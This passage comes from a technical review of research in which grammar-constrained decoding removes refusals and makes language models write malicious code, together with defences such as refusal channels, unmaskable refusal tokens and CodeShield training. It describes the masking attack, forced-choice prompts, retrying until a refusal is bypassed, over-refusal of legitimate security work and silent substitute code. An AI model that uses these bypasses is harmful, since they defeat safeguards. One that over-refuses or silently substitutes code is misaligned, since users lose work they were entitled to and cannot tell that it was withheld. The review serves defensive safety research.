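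On RMCBench, LLaMA3-8B's malicious rate did rise, but only from 36.45% to 38.83%.

### How reliable the figures are

The high baselines weaken the evidence from the local models. Qwen2.5-7B produced harmful output for 72% of the requests with no constraint, so there was little safe behaviour for a grammar to remove. The API models and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are a better test of whether a mask defeats safety training, because their baselines were between 13% and 32%. Most of them also showed larger increases. Neither measure counts refusals directly, so the figures don't show how many of the harmless responses without a grammar were refusals rather than failed attempts.

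To check the automated judge, the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen responses by hand. Their labels matched the judge's 87% of the time for attack success and 85% for malicious rate, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A bigger concern than sampling error is that the judge may make more mistakes on masked outputs, which are always code, than on prose refusals. This would happen if it tends to flag any code that resembles an attack. Readers can't check for this bias because the paper gives only one overall agreement figure for each measure. The bias could easily explain LLaMA3-8B's three-point rise in attack success on RMCBench, but it could hardly explain the average rise of 45 points on the API models.

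None of the paper's comparison conditions isolates the effect of asking only for code in the prompt, without a mask. A model might comply more often simply because the user has specified a format.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) made a similar comparison in a much milder setting. It measured how often models that take customer orders accepted an unsafe order, with prompt instructions alone and with a JSON schema added. The schema did not raise this rate in any of the four models. The rate fell from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B.

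This result counts against any claim that constrained decoding makes models less safe in general, but it is consistent with the results for malicious code. A mask should increase harmful output only if it excludes safe responses that the model would otherwise have given. In the ordering task, the schema probably excluded mostly malformed records.

In the API tests, Zhang and his co-authors reached each model through only one provider, so the effects of the model can't be separated from those of the service. Providers implement constrained decoding differently, and some may run additional safety checks that outsiders can't see. The researchers present their results as evidence of a general risk and do not claim that every implementation behaves alike.

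As of early October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated these measurements, so the estimated size of the effect is based on one team's work. Neither OpenAI nor Fireworks AI appears to have responded to the measurements publicly. The researchers share the attack code only with other researchers, for controlled use, which is a reasonable precaution but may slow replication.

### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful answers

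A prompt can also leave a model without an acceptable way to refuse, even though every token remains available. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories such as fraud and violence, and translated them into English. Each question came with four harmful answers and no option to decline.

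The team put the questions to 14 models in seven formats. The loosest format gave the question without answer choices, and stricter formats told the model to pick an answer and explain it. An attack counted as successful only if the model supported a harmful answer in substance, so picking a letter without supporting the answer was not enough. The percentages are not comparable with those for code because the tests are different.

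In Chinese, the models' average attack success rate rose from 5% for the open question to 56% for a forced choice with an explanation. In English, it rose from 6% to 56%. On a stricter measure, which requires concrete harmful reasoning or detail rather than just endorsement of an answer, the forced-choice rates were still 53% in Chinese and 52% in English. In Chinese, GPT-4o went from 1% to 31%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0% to 72%.

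More demanding formats did not always produce more harm. Many models began to refuse again when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, possibly because such a request is more obviously harmful than a request to choose an answer. By the last format, the stricter measure had dropped to 32% in Chinese and 44% in English.

Across all seven formats and both languages, neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 6% on the questions that people had written. But on a further set of Chinese questions, written by GPT-5, GPT-5 reached 82.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99.7%. When the team asked those same questions without any answers to choose from, both models were at 5.3%. Chen and colleagues caution that the generated questions may also differ from the human-written ones in wording and directness, or be closer to the boundary of what counts as harmful. Still, the results suggest that a low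 score on one set of constrained questions doesn't prove a model is safe.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the four answers with harmless ones. On the stricter measure, the share of harmful responses from four models fell from 27–71% to at most 2%, although the models still usually chose an answer. The pressure to complete a multiple-choice question therefore produced little harmful content unless the answers on offer were harmful too.

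In the multiple-choice test, every answer that fits the format is harmful, whereas a Python grammar always accepts countless harmless programs. The study did not mix harmful and harmless answers, so it can't show which a model would prefer if it could not refuse. That preference determines the share of harmful code under a mask.

The study also used no masking, so a model could have ignored the format and refused in prose at any point. The results show that the form of a task can weaken refusal, but they do not show what happens when a decoder makes refusal impossible. In the local code tests, the researchers changed only the decoder and left the prompt alone. Changing either the form of the task or the decoder can therefore increase harmful output, and a system that combines a restrictive prompt with a mask might be exposed to both effects.

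### Adding a refusal option and training on the format

Chen and colleagues then added a fifth answer, which stated a refusal, to the English questions. Attack success in the forced-choice format changed as follows:

| Model | Four harmful answers | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
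| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

All six models could already have refused without the new answer, but it made refusal one of the ways to complete the task. That was enough to remove most of the harm for five of them. A general instruction to put safety first worked equally well for GPT-4o, the only model the researchers tried it on.

The explicit refusal option hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, which chose it in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. A model could also rarely select a refusal option inside a grammar.

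Training helped, although the extra answer had not. In a small pilot, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. Attack success on 60 held-out harmful questions fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of 60 held-out harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

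The harmless examples were necessary. In an earlier attempt without them, the model learned to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too, apparently because it associated refusal with the format rather than the content. A model trained to be safe under a code grammar could similarly learn to sabotage legitimate programs.

The pilot is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and the held-out questions used the same format as the training data. Even with zero failures in 60, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The training taught the model to decline, but a code grammar could still prevent it from doing so.

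## Keeping valid output and a clear refusal together

A service that offers constrained decoding should ideally meet four requirements:

1. Withholding: a harmful request yields no harmful content.
2. Validity: the caller's grammar accepts every reply.
3. Visibility: the calling program can tell a refusal from an answer.
4. Service: legitimate requests get answers as good as they would without the defence.

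Any three of the four requirements are fairly easy to meet together. Ordinary masking doesn't withhold harmful code, an ordinary chat refusal isn't valid output, and returning harmless code in place of a refusal doesn't show the user that the request was refused. Sending everyone an empty program would meet every requirement except the last.

### Why the requirements conflict

Suppose a caller supplies a grammar $G$, and the calling program uses a rule $D$ to sort each reply into "answer" or "refusal". If $G$ contains no recognisable refusal, then $D(y)$ is "answer" for every $y$ in $L(G)$. Validity requires every reply to be in $L(G)$, so the program treats every reply as an answer, including the reply to a harmful request, and visibility fails.

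This argument holds regardless of how the provider trained the model or which filters it runs. Training and filters can change which member of $L(G)$ the caller receives, but they can't add a refusal to $L(G)$.

Recognising a refusal depends on the caller as well as the grammar. Most Python grammars accept comments, and a caller could agree to treat one particular comment as a refusal. But callers can also write grammars that don't allow comments, and many JSON schemas have no unused value that could signal a refusal. If a schema holds a single true-or-false field, for example, "false" is already an ordinary answer. The `pass` that GPT-5 often returned is also ambiguous, because it is a correct answer to a request for a placeholder function.

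The argument assumes that the caller receives only the text of the reply, that the caller alone determines the grammar, and that the grammar applies from the first token. A provider can change any of these conditions by sending a refusal outside the text, adding a refusal to the grammar, or letting the model refuse before the grammar applies.

A small example helps compare these designs. A program sends each user's request to a coding service along with a Python grammar, saves the reply as a file and runs it in a test environment. One user asks for a script that renames photos by date, and another asks for one that steals saved passwords.

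### A refusal result outside the grammar

In this design, each response carries a label that tells the calling program whether it holds an answer or a refusal:

```
result = answer(program that the grammar accepts)
       | refusal(reason)
```

Output then has to be valid only when the service labels it as an answer. For the photo request, the decoder applies the mask, the parser accepts the finished script, and the service labels it as an answer. The calling program reads the label, saves the file and runs it. For the password request, the model or a safety check triggers a refusal, the decoder stops applying the grammar, and nothing goes to the Python parser. The calling program reads the label and shows the user the reason for the refusal.

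OpenAI introduced a channel of this kind in 2024, along with its support for JSON schemas. A response has a `refusal` field, separate from the content field. In a newer interface, OpenAI instead gives refusals their own item type within the response. Its sample code for both versions checks for a refusal before using the data.

A program that checks only the finish reason, the field that records why generation ended, will miss a refusal. In the launch post's example, a refused request has the finish reason "stop", the same value as a completed answer.

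Anthropic signals a refusal in the equivalent field, the stop reason. The response can also include the policy area involved. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five areas, including "cyber" for requests that could help with malware or exploits.

Software that expects only output matching the schema can fail in several ways when it receives a refusal, and a crash is probably the best of them. In Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the Java example throws an exception if the response contains no text, while the C# example prints nothing and continues. A Python sample in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* checks for a refusal and otherwise falls back on an empty string if it finds no text. A developer who copied the fallback but not the check could save an empty file for the password request. It would run without an error, and the test environment would report success.

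A refusal that cuts off output halfway is more dangerous for code than for JSON. Half a JSON record usually lacks a closing brace and doesn't parse, but half a Python program often still parses. For example, a safety check might wrongly stop the generation of a database script just after the line that deletes an old table. If the calling program ignores the refusal label, it may run the deletion without the steps that should have followed.

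Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that operators who monitor error rates won't see refusals there, because a refusal counts as a successful response. The service also lists a refused request in a batch as "succeeded".

Many programs also retry when a reply doesn't parse. If a program treats a refusal as a formatting error, it may resend the request until it gets code. If a model refuses 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one reply that isn't a refusal in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. Making refusals visible therefore also helps to withhold the code, because a program can stop retrying only if it detects the refusal.

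### Refusals from the model and stops from a classifier

A label only communicates a refusal, which may come from the model or from a classifier, a separate system that watches for harmful content and can end the response. A mask limits what the model can write, but the classifier works outside the mask, so no grammar can prevent it from ending the response. The classifier has to recognise the harm, but it can act however little probability the model gives to refusing.

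Anthropic returns the refusal stop reason when a classifier intervenes, but returns a refusal that the model writes as an ordinary text response. This is hard to reconcile with the company's promise that a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The promise makes sense for classifier stops, which can end a response at any point. But if Claude writes the refusal itself and the service treats it as ordinary text, the grammar might constrain it like any other text. Anthropic's documentation doesn't settle the question.

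OpenAI's documentation is ambiguous in a different way. The guide's text attributes refusals to the model, but a comment in its sample code attributes them to "the OpenAI safety system". The sample code handles a content-filter stop separately. In that case, the service halts generation because the output included restricted content, which may leave the JSON incomplete. The launch post describes the mask in some detail but does not explain how a refusal gets past it.

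Classifier stops can also arrive too late. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output that precedes a refusal, but an attacker who receives the response as the model writes it can keep the part of the program already sent. A service could avoid this by holding back the reply until the check has finished, though this would delay replies for everyone.

Mistaken refusals hurt legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger its cyber category. It charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, cyber was not one of them, which suggests that these mistakes are not rare.

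To reduce the damage, Anthropic lets developers have another Claude model retry a request that a classifier has declined. Refusals written by the model itself do not trigger the retry. If a classifier stopped the photo script by mistake, the second model might return a normal answer. When the classifier declines before any output, the first item in the response is a notice of the handover, so a program that always reads the first item as the answer will fail. The second model applies its own safeguards to the password request, and if every model in the chain declines, the caller receives the last refusal.

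### A reserved branch in every grammar

A provider can also keep refusals inside the grammar by adding one to whatever the caller supplies. Let $\rho$ be a reserved marker that begins no output in $L(G)$, and let $E$ be a short list of permitted explanations. The service then decodes with an extended grammar $G^{+}$, where

$$L(G^{+}) = L(G) \cup \{\rho e : e \in E\}$$

At the first step, the mask allows $\rho$ and every token that can begin a Python program. For the photo request, the model should give $\rho$ almost no probability. It starts a program, and from then on the original grammar applies. For the password request, the model chooses $\rho$, the mask then allows only the explanations in $E$, and the service's parser recognises the result as a refusal.

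The list $E$ needs to be short, because if the branch allowed any text after the marker, a model could write harmful code there.

The choice of marker determines how older software fails. If $\rho$ is not legal Python, a calling program written only for the original grammar gets a syntax error and stops. If $\rho$ is a comment, the same program runs it and reports success. A marker that breaks the caller's parser is therefore safer. With JSON, a strict validator rejects a refusal record because the expected fields are missing, but a lenient program may fill those fields with default values and treat the record as data.

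The service can avoid these failures by detecting the marker and converting it into a labelled refusal before sending the reply. The model can then refuse through the branch, and the caller can recognise the refusal by its label. OpenAI may do something like this internally, but it has not described its method.

The model also has to choose the refusal branch. Like a refusal written as a comment, an unfamiliar marker may be too improbable to appear often. If the trained model in the three-class example gave the marker a probability of 0.0001, it would make up only about 0.3% of masked outputs. Adding a branch without training, or at least prompting, the model to choose it would therefore achieve very little. Even the explicit refusal option in the multiple-choice test by Chen and colleagues did not help every model.

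Developers can build a similar branch into their own schemas, but providers limit how they do it. OpenAI does not allow a choice between alternatives at the top level of a schema, so developers have to put the choice between an answer and a refusal one level down, and every program that reads the reply has to look for it there. Anthropic allows at most 16 parameters with alternative types across the strict schemas in a request, because each one means much more computation to compile the grammar.

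If a schema has a refusal field and a code field, the refusal field has to come first, because otherwise the model will have written the code before it can decline. OpenAI's service writes fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic's writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional refusal field can end up after the code even if the developer listed it first. The schema also has to offer an alternative without the code field, because otherwise the model has to fill in that field even after refusing.

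OpenAI suggests a looser version for input that doesn't fit the task, in which the prompt tells the model to return empty parameters or a specific sentence. The sentence could work as a visible refusal if the schema has a text field. Empty parameters are less clear, because they may also be a correct result.

An honest developer can add a refusal branch to the grammar to protect against malicious users, but a malicious developer would leave it out. Protecting against malicious developers requires the provider to add the branch to every grammar.

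### A free stage before the constraint

If the grammar doesn't apply from the first token, the model can refuse in the way it learned. In this design, the decoder starts without a mask and turns the grammar on only if the model signals that it will answer rather than refuse. Serving software already has most of the parts needed for this, including the triggers in XGrammar.

For the photo request, the model first writes a short signal that it will go ahead. The decoder then switches to the Python grammar, and the model writes the script. The service removes the signal, so the parser and the calling program receive only code. For the password request, the model writes an ordinary refusal and stops. The decoder never applies the mask, and the service returns the text with a refusal label.

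This design benefits from the model's existing refusals. If the model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests in the free stage, the share that yields harmful output can't exceed $1 - r$, whatever the grammar does afterwards. In the three-class example, $r$ is 0.97, so at most 3% of harmful requests would produce harmful code, compared with 90% when the mask applies from the start.

This estimate assumes that the model refuses as often in the free stage as it does in chat, which may be optimistic. A model might refuse less often when it is about to write code, as the models that Gupta and colleagues tested did when they had tools.

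Some requests look harmless, and the harm becomes clear only as the model writes the program. Once the grammar is on, the model cannot return to the free stage unless the designers provide a way back. A free stage therefore works best when the request itself reveals the harm.

This design causes more problems than the others for software that expects only the schema. If the service forwards the free text, the parser rejects even the photo script, because a sentence comes before it. If the service removes the free text from answers but returns refusals as unlabeled plain text, the parser fails only on refusals, and the program may treat these as malformed code. Callers also wait longer for the first line of code, and the free stage can affect the accuracy of the answer.

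The model must be able to refuse before the grammar constraint applies. Anthropic presents its unconstrained reasoning stage as room to think, not as a chance to refuse. If a model decided while reasoning to decline, and the decoder then applied the grammar anyway, that decision would not reach the caller. The model might still be less likely to write harmful code after such reasoning, but the design wouldn't guarantee it.

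A common substitute is to put a text field for reasoning before the answer in the schema, which OpenAI's launch post recommends to improve answers. This has the same weakness, because the model can object in the reasoning field but the grammar still forces it to fill in the answer. On Anthropic's service, the reasoning field can itself cause a refusal. Anthropic has a separate refusal category for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and it lists reasoning fields in JSON output among the common triggers. It advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

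### Refusal tokens that a grammar cannot mask

A reserved branch at the first step and a free stage both ask the model to decide early. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, suggest keeping a refusal available throughout generation. They propose "unmaskable refusal tokens", which remain possible under any grammar that a user supplies. Let $\rho$ now be a single token of this kind. The mask becomes

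$$\pi_{G,\rho}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y_t \in V_G(y_{<t}) \cup \{\rho\}\,]$$

For the password request, the model could emit $\rho$ as the first token or after fifty lines, and the service would then discard the draft and return a refusal. The exemption has to be explicit because, according to the paper, a grammar can also mask the stop token. A model that has learned to stop when its output becomes harmful must then continue, perhaps with worse text.

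Zhang and colleagues also suggest audit tokens, which the grammar would ignore. A model could emit one to flag its output as unsafe while the surrounding text stayed valid. The service would have to decide how to respond, for instance by withholding the reply or sending it to a reviewer. The proposal would combine audit tokens with a record of where each token came from, which could help a reviewer distinguish text that the grammar forced from text that the model chose.

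The paper only sketches this approach and doesn't report testing it, so it gives no evidence of how often a model would choose such a token for a harmful request or by mistake. The researchers disclosed the weaknesses they found to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and they say they can't see what protections the companies have since added.

False alarms would need attention because a small chance of refusal at each step adds up over a long program. If the model gave $\rho$ a probability of 0.0001 at every step of a legitimate 1,000-token program, the chance of an accidental refusal would be $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. To keep that chance below 0.1%, the probability per step would have to be about one in a million.

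The mask can make this worse. Chat models often introduce code with a sentence such as "Here is the script". Suppose a model's first step gives probability 0.99 to tokens that begin such an introduction, 0.0099 to tokens that can begin a program, and 0.0001 to $\rho$. Masking removes the introduction and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 100, so the chance of a refusal rises from 0.01% to 1%, even though the request is harmless.

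A decoder could avoid this inflation by sampling once before it applies the mask. If the sample is $\rho$, the service refuses. Otherwise the decoder applies the ordinary mask, which excludes $\rho$, and samples again. The chance of a refusal at each step would then equal the model's own probability for $\rho$. The model would still need to be trained to use $\rho$, because otherwise it would put its probability on prose refusals.

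### Which constraints the documented channels cover

OpenAI and Anthropic document their refusal channels most fully for JSON schemas. Coverage of the other kinds of constraint is less complete:

| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | Separate refusal field, or a refusal item in the newer interface | Refusal stop reason, which takes precedence over the schema |
| Strict tool call | The 2024 promise about refusals includes function calling | The general stop reason applies; the guide to strict tools adds no refusal result of its own |
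| Custom grammar | The promise about refusals concerns JSON schemas | Callers can't supply one |

OpenAI's launch post presents strict function calls and JSON replies as two forms of one feature and says the feature still lets the model refuse. However, its example for function calls reads the arguments of the first call without checking for a refusal. A program built on that example would probably crash if the model declined.

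When a model calls a strict tool, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool's name is valid and that its inputs match the schema. If the model isn't required to call a tool, it can decline in prose. It may lose that option when a developer combines strict tools with a JSON schema for the final reply, because both the tool calls and the reply are then constrained. The classifier can still stop the response.

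A stop in the middle of a tool call creates a further risk. When another model takes over after a refusal, Anthropic tells developers to remove unfinished reasoning and any pre-handover calls to their own tools before sending the conversation back. A program that ran such a call as soon as it arrived would already have acted on output that the service later withdrew.

The largest gap concerns custom grammars. Developers need these constraints for most programming languages, and GPT-5 wrote more harmful code under them on OpenAI's service.

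### Who controls the decoder

All of these designs work only if someone other than the attacker runs the decoder. A hosted service compiles the caller's grammar, computes the mask, and decides what output to return. It can add $\rho$ to every mask, begin every response with a free stage, or run a classifier. The caller can't turn these measures off by choosing a different grammar from those the service accepts.

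Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware controls all of these mechanisms. The exemption for $\rho$ would be a small piece of the serving software, not the model, so anyone who can edit that software can remove it. They can also skip the free stage or delete a reserved branch from the grammar. Training a model to use a refusal token would not prevent this, because the decoder could exclude that token like any other.

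Open-weight models on a host such as Fireworks AI are an intermediate case. A developer could train a model to use a refusal token and publish the weights, but each host would decide whether its decoder allowed the token. The same model might then refuse visibly on one service and not on another.

When a company runs an open-weight model for its staff or customers, the company controls the decoder, not the users. It could adopt any of the three designs, and open-source servers such as vLLM could make this easier by including a refusal branch by default. That default would also help honest people who run models for themselves, since they would see a refusal instead of a strange or broken program. It would not stop someone who wants harmful code and is willing to change the default. Any protection against that person has to come from the model's weights.

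## Training models to write harmless code

Controlling the grammar doesn't give a caller control of the model's weights, so safe behaviour trained into the weights could survive a mask, provided it takes the form of code. Zhang, Lu and Li used this principle to develop a training method called CodeShield, which they published in June 2026 with their measurements of the attack. (Meta has an unrelated tool of the same name.) They assume that the developer can train the model but can't rely on filters once it is in use, because someone who downloads a model decides how to run it, and a filter on a hosted service adds delay.

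CodeShield teaches a model this order of preference for responses to a harmful request:

$$\text{refusal in prose} \;\succ\; \text{harmless substitute code} \;\succ\; \text{harmful code}$$

If the model can write prose, it should refuse a harmful request. If a grammar excludes prose, the model should write what the paper calls honeypot code, which is valid code unrelated to the request.

### How CodeShield builds its training data

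The researchers started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing safety data set, and had a language model pick out the requests for malicious code. This gave them 744 requests, and a second model expanded the set to 2,000. For each request they collected three kinds of response:

- a refusal in prose, written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- five snippets of ordinary code, drawn at random from OpenCodeInstruct, a large data set for training coding models
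- a harmful program, written under a grammar by the model that was about to receive the training

Each snippet goes into two preference pairs. One pair ranks the refusal above the snippet, and the other ranks the snippet above the harmful program. Five snippets make ten pairs per request, or 20,000 pairs in all. The training uses the standard DPO objective. It also includes 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to limit any loss of coding skill.

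In the three-class example, refusal training left harmful code at 0.027 and harmless code at 0.003. Ranking a harmless snippet above a harmful program raises $s/h$, the ratio of harmless to harmful code, which determines the harmful share under a mask. Ranking the refusal above the snippet protects the model's behaviour in chat. Without that pair, the model might learn to answer harmful requests with random code even when it could refuse.

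The snippets are easy to produce, because nobody has to write a safe counterpart to each piece of malware. The model itself writes the harmful programs under a grammar, so the training lowers the probability of the kind of code that a mask would expose.

Even so, the design does not guarantee that the ratio will improve. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses in a pair, and the gap can widen while both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In another experiment, they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two responses had similar representations inside the model contributed most to the displacement.

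Something similar could happen with CodeShield. Training might make both the snippet and the harmful program less probable, but other harmful programs might become more probable. Only tests on new requests can show which programs became more probable.

### Results compared with refusal-only training

Zhang, Lu and Li trained three models with CodeShield. For comparison, they gave the same models refusal-only training, in which no pair contains a harmless program. Both kinds of training used the same requests, training settings and general coding tasks. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over RMCBench and MalwareBench.

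| Model | Decoding | Untreated | Refusal-only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.36% | 5.41% | 2.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Grammar | 83.11% | 77.39% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.88% | 34.33% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 84.28% | 45.53% | 5.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Free | 54.46% | 9.52% | 4.82% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Grammar | 66.74% | 46.64% | 7.87% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behaves much like the three-class example. After refusal-only training, it was the safest of the three models in free decoding but by far the least safe under a grammar, so anyone who tested only in chat would have picked the wrong model.

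Refusal-only training worked better on the other two models, lowering attack success under a grammar by about 39 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for LLaMA3-8B. The paper calls this kind of training "largely ineffective" under a grammar, which is fair for the Coder model but too harsh for the other two. But close to half of the harmful requests to those two models still succeeded.

The differences look larger as odds. If we treat each average as a single harmful share, CodeShield cut the odds of harmful output under a grammar by a factor of about 83 for the Coder model, 90 for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 for LLaMA3-8B. Refusal-only training cut them by factors of about 1.4, 6.4 and 2.3, respectively. Going from 90% harmful code to 10% in the three-class example would cut the odds by a factor of 81, which is close to CodeShield's reductions for the Coder model and Qwen2.5-7B.

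The malicious rate under a grammar was 1.9% to 3.3% after CodeShield, compared with 24% to 45% after refusal-only training. Roughly a third to a half of the remaining harmful outputs therefore still did what the user asked.

Part of CodeShield's advantage might come from more training, since it makes ten pairs per request, whereas a refusal-only data set has one natural pair. But extra repetition alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 77% to 6%.

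The results also partly address the earlier concern that the automated judge might label too much code as harmful. Under a grammar, all of CodeShield's outputs are code too, yet the judge flagged only 6% to 8% of them. This suggests it wasn't treating code as harmful in itself, though it may still overcount programs that merely resemble an attack.

After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B unexpectedly produced harmful output more often in free decoding (22.60% of requests) than under a grammar (5.61%). An attacker would get more harmful output without the grammar, so 22.60% is the more realistic measure of this model's safety. One possible reason for the gap is that the harmful examples in the training data were all bare code written under a grammar, whereas a free reply can mix code with explanation.

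Both measures count only harm, so they do not show how often a model with CodeShield training still refuses in prose when it can, or how often it returns unrelated code instead.

### Why the substitutes vary in structure

A single safe reply, such as a comment that declines the request, would be easier to teach and for an honest user to understand, but it protects the model only while the grammar allows that reply. GPT-5 tended to answer with `pass`, and attacks on it succeeded more often when the researchers disallowed that statement. Malicious programs rarely need `pass` or comments, so an attacker loses little by excluding them.

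Suppose that under a standard grammar, a model gives 90% of its probability to one fixed harmless reply, 5% to other harmless programs and 5% to harmful ones. A grammar that excludes the fixed reply raises the harmful share from 5% to 50%. If the model instead spreads the 95% evenly over a hundred harmless programs with different structures, excluding one of them raises the harmful share only to about 5.05%. A grammar that excluded most of them would have to ban constructs like loops and function definitions, which malicious programs generally also need.

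Random snippets provide this variety without anyone having to design it. On the two Qwen models, attack success tended to fall as the number of snippets per request rose from one to ten.

They also tested CodeShield against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence and can revise the grammar in response to the model's replies. Attack success changed as follows:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard grammar | Adaptive attacker |
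|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RMCBench | 7.69% | 6.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MalwareBench | 3.44% | 4.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMCBench | 7.88% | 12.64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MalwareBench | 3.33% | 8.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RMCBench | 6.04% | 10.80% |
| LLaMA3-8B | MalwareBench | 9.69% | 8.79% |

The rate rose in four of the six cases and fell in two, and the highest was 12.64%. The average rose from 6.3% to 8.5%. The researchers call this a small increase, which is reasonable for the average but less so for Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate on MalwareBench more than doubled. All six rates remain far below those of the untreated models. The malicious rate rose in three cases and fell in three, reaching at most 7.32%.

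The test probably understates what a determined attacker could do. It counted only the last response to each request, whereas a real attacker would keep any harmful program that came earlier. The attacker in the test also changed only the grammar, without adding jailbreak wording to the prompt, although the paper's threat model allows arbitrary prompts as well.

### Untested models and retrained weights

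The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial coding services. A larger model might learn the preference more thoroughly, or might know many more ways to write a harmful program than 2,000 examples can cover. The CodeShield results cover only Python, although C++ and Java grammars also raised attack success in the untreated models. JSON schemas are another gap, because a text field in a JSON record can hold harmful prose or code.

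The same research group designed the method and ran all the tests. It has released CodeShield's full source code, so other groups can check the results more easily than the attack measurements.

A more basic limit is that anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, and this takes very little data. Zhang, Lu and Li present CodeShield partly as protection for models that people run themselves, but they consider only attackers who choose prompts and grammars. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on three different sets of 300 harmful examples. All three weakened its refusals of malicious code. The most damaging set contained general harmful requests, not requests for code. After training on it, the model's attack success rate was 91.63% on MalwareBench and 97.19% on RMCBench, so an attacker would have little need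 to constrain its output with a grammar.

Tian and his co-authors did not test a model trained with CodeShield. A preference for harmless code might be somewhat harder to remove than a refusal, but there is little reason to expect it to be much harder, since a fairly small amount of fine-tuning created it.

Their own defence, SafeHold, keeps a model's refusals close to the original ones while the model learns from a user's data. It lowered attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. But it works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, because a user who fine-tunes downloaded weights can leave it out.

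CodeShield is therefore most useful on hosted services, where callers can supply a grammar but can't change the weights. It may also protect people who run a downloaded model without modifying it and don't want to make it less safe.

### Legitimate users who receive substitute code

The most serious objection to CodeShield is that the model may mistake a legitimate request for an attack. Suppose a security analyst at a hospital asks for a script that searches login records for signs of password theft, and her software restricts the model's output to a Python grammar. If the model misjudges her request, it may return a function that sorts a list of dates instead. The function parses, passes a type check and runs, and nothing in the reply indicates a refusal.

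If the analyst reads the code, she will see that it is irrelevant, but she will probably conclude that the model is bad at writing code. She may rephrase the request several times without learning that its subject was the problem. If her software runs the script automatically, she may not notice that the code is irrelevant. If the script was supposed to look for stolen passwords, she could easily take an empty result to mean that there were none.

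Models do misjudge this kind of request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems in a cybersecurity competition. All the prompts were legitimate, but the models either refused or gave vague answers that avoided useful detail for 12.2% of them. This rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means making a computer more difficult to attack.

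Explaining the purpose did not seem to help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing those statements from the same prompts lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also covers only ordinary refusals, so it can't show how often a model with CodeShield training would substitute code.

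Campbell et al. worry most about software agents, which may "fail silently" by reporting a task as complete when the model has declined part of it. They infer this risk from the refusal rates and did not measure it. CodeShield would make such a failure even harder to detect, because the reply would contain no apology for the agent to find.

Most substitute code might go to legitimate users even if the model is fairly accurate. Suppose a model receives 2,000 legitimate requests about security and 100 malicious ones. If it substitutes code for 12% of the legitimate requests and 94% of the malicious ones, 240 legitimate users and 94 attackers receive substitute code. These numbers are made up, but malicious requests are presumably much rarer than legitimate security work on most services.

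Zhang, Lu and Li did not test how often CodeShield replaces code that a legitimate user asked for. The general coding benchmarks they ran consist of short programming exercises that look nothing like an attack. The 40,000 ordinary tasks in the training data probably make the model less likely to sabotage routine work, much as harmless examples did in the pilot by Chen and colleagues. But a request to analyse malware is more like the 2,000 harmful requests than a typical exercise. Developers could add legitimate security tasks with correct solutions to the training data, and hold some back to measure how often the model wrongly replaces code.

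### Substitution and honesty

The term "honeypot" comes from computer security, where it means a decoy that attackers mistake for a real target. Some defences for language models try to fool the attacker. For example, *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system in which one component gives attackers evasive replies that seem useful.

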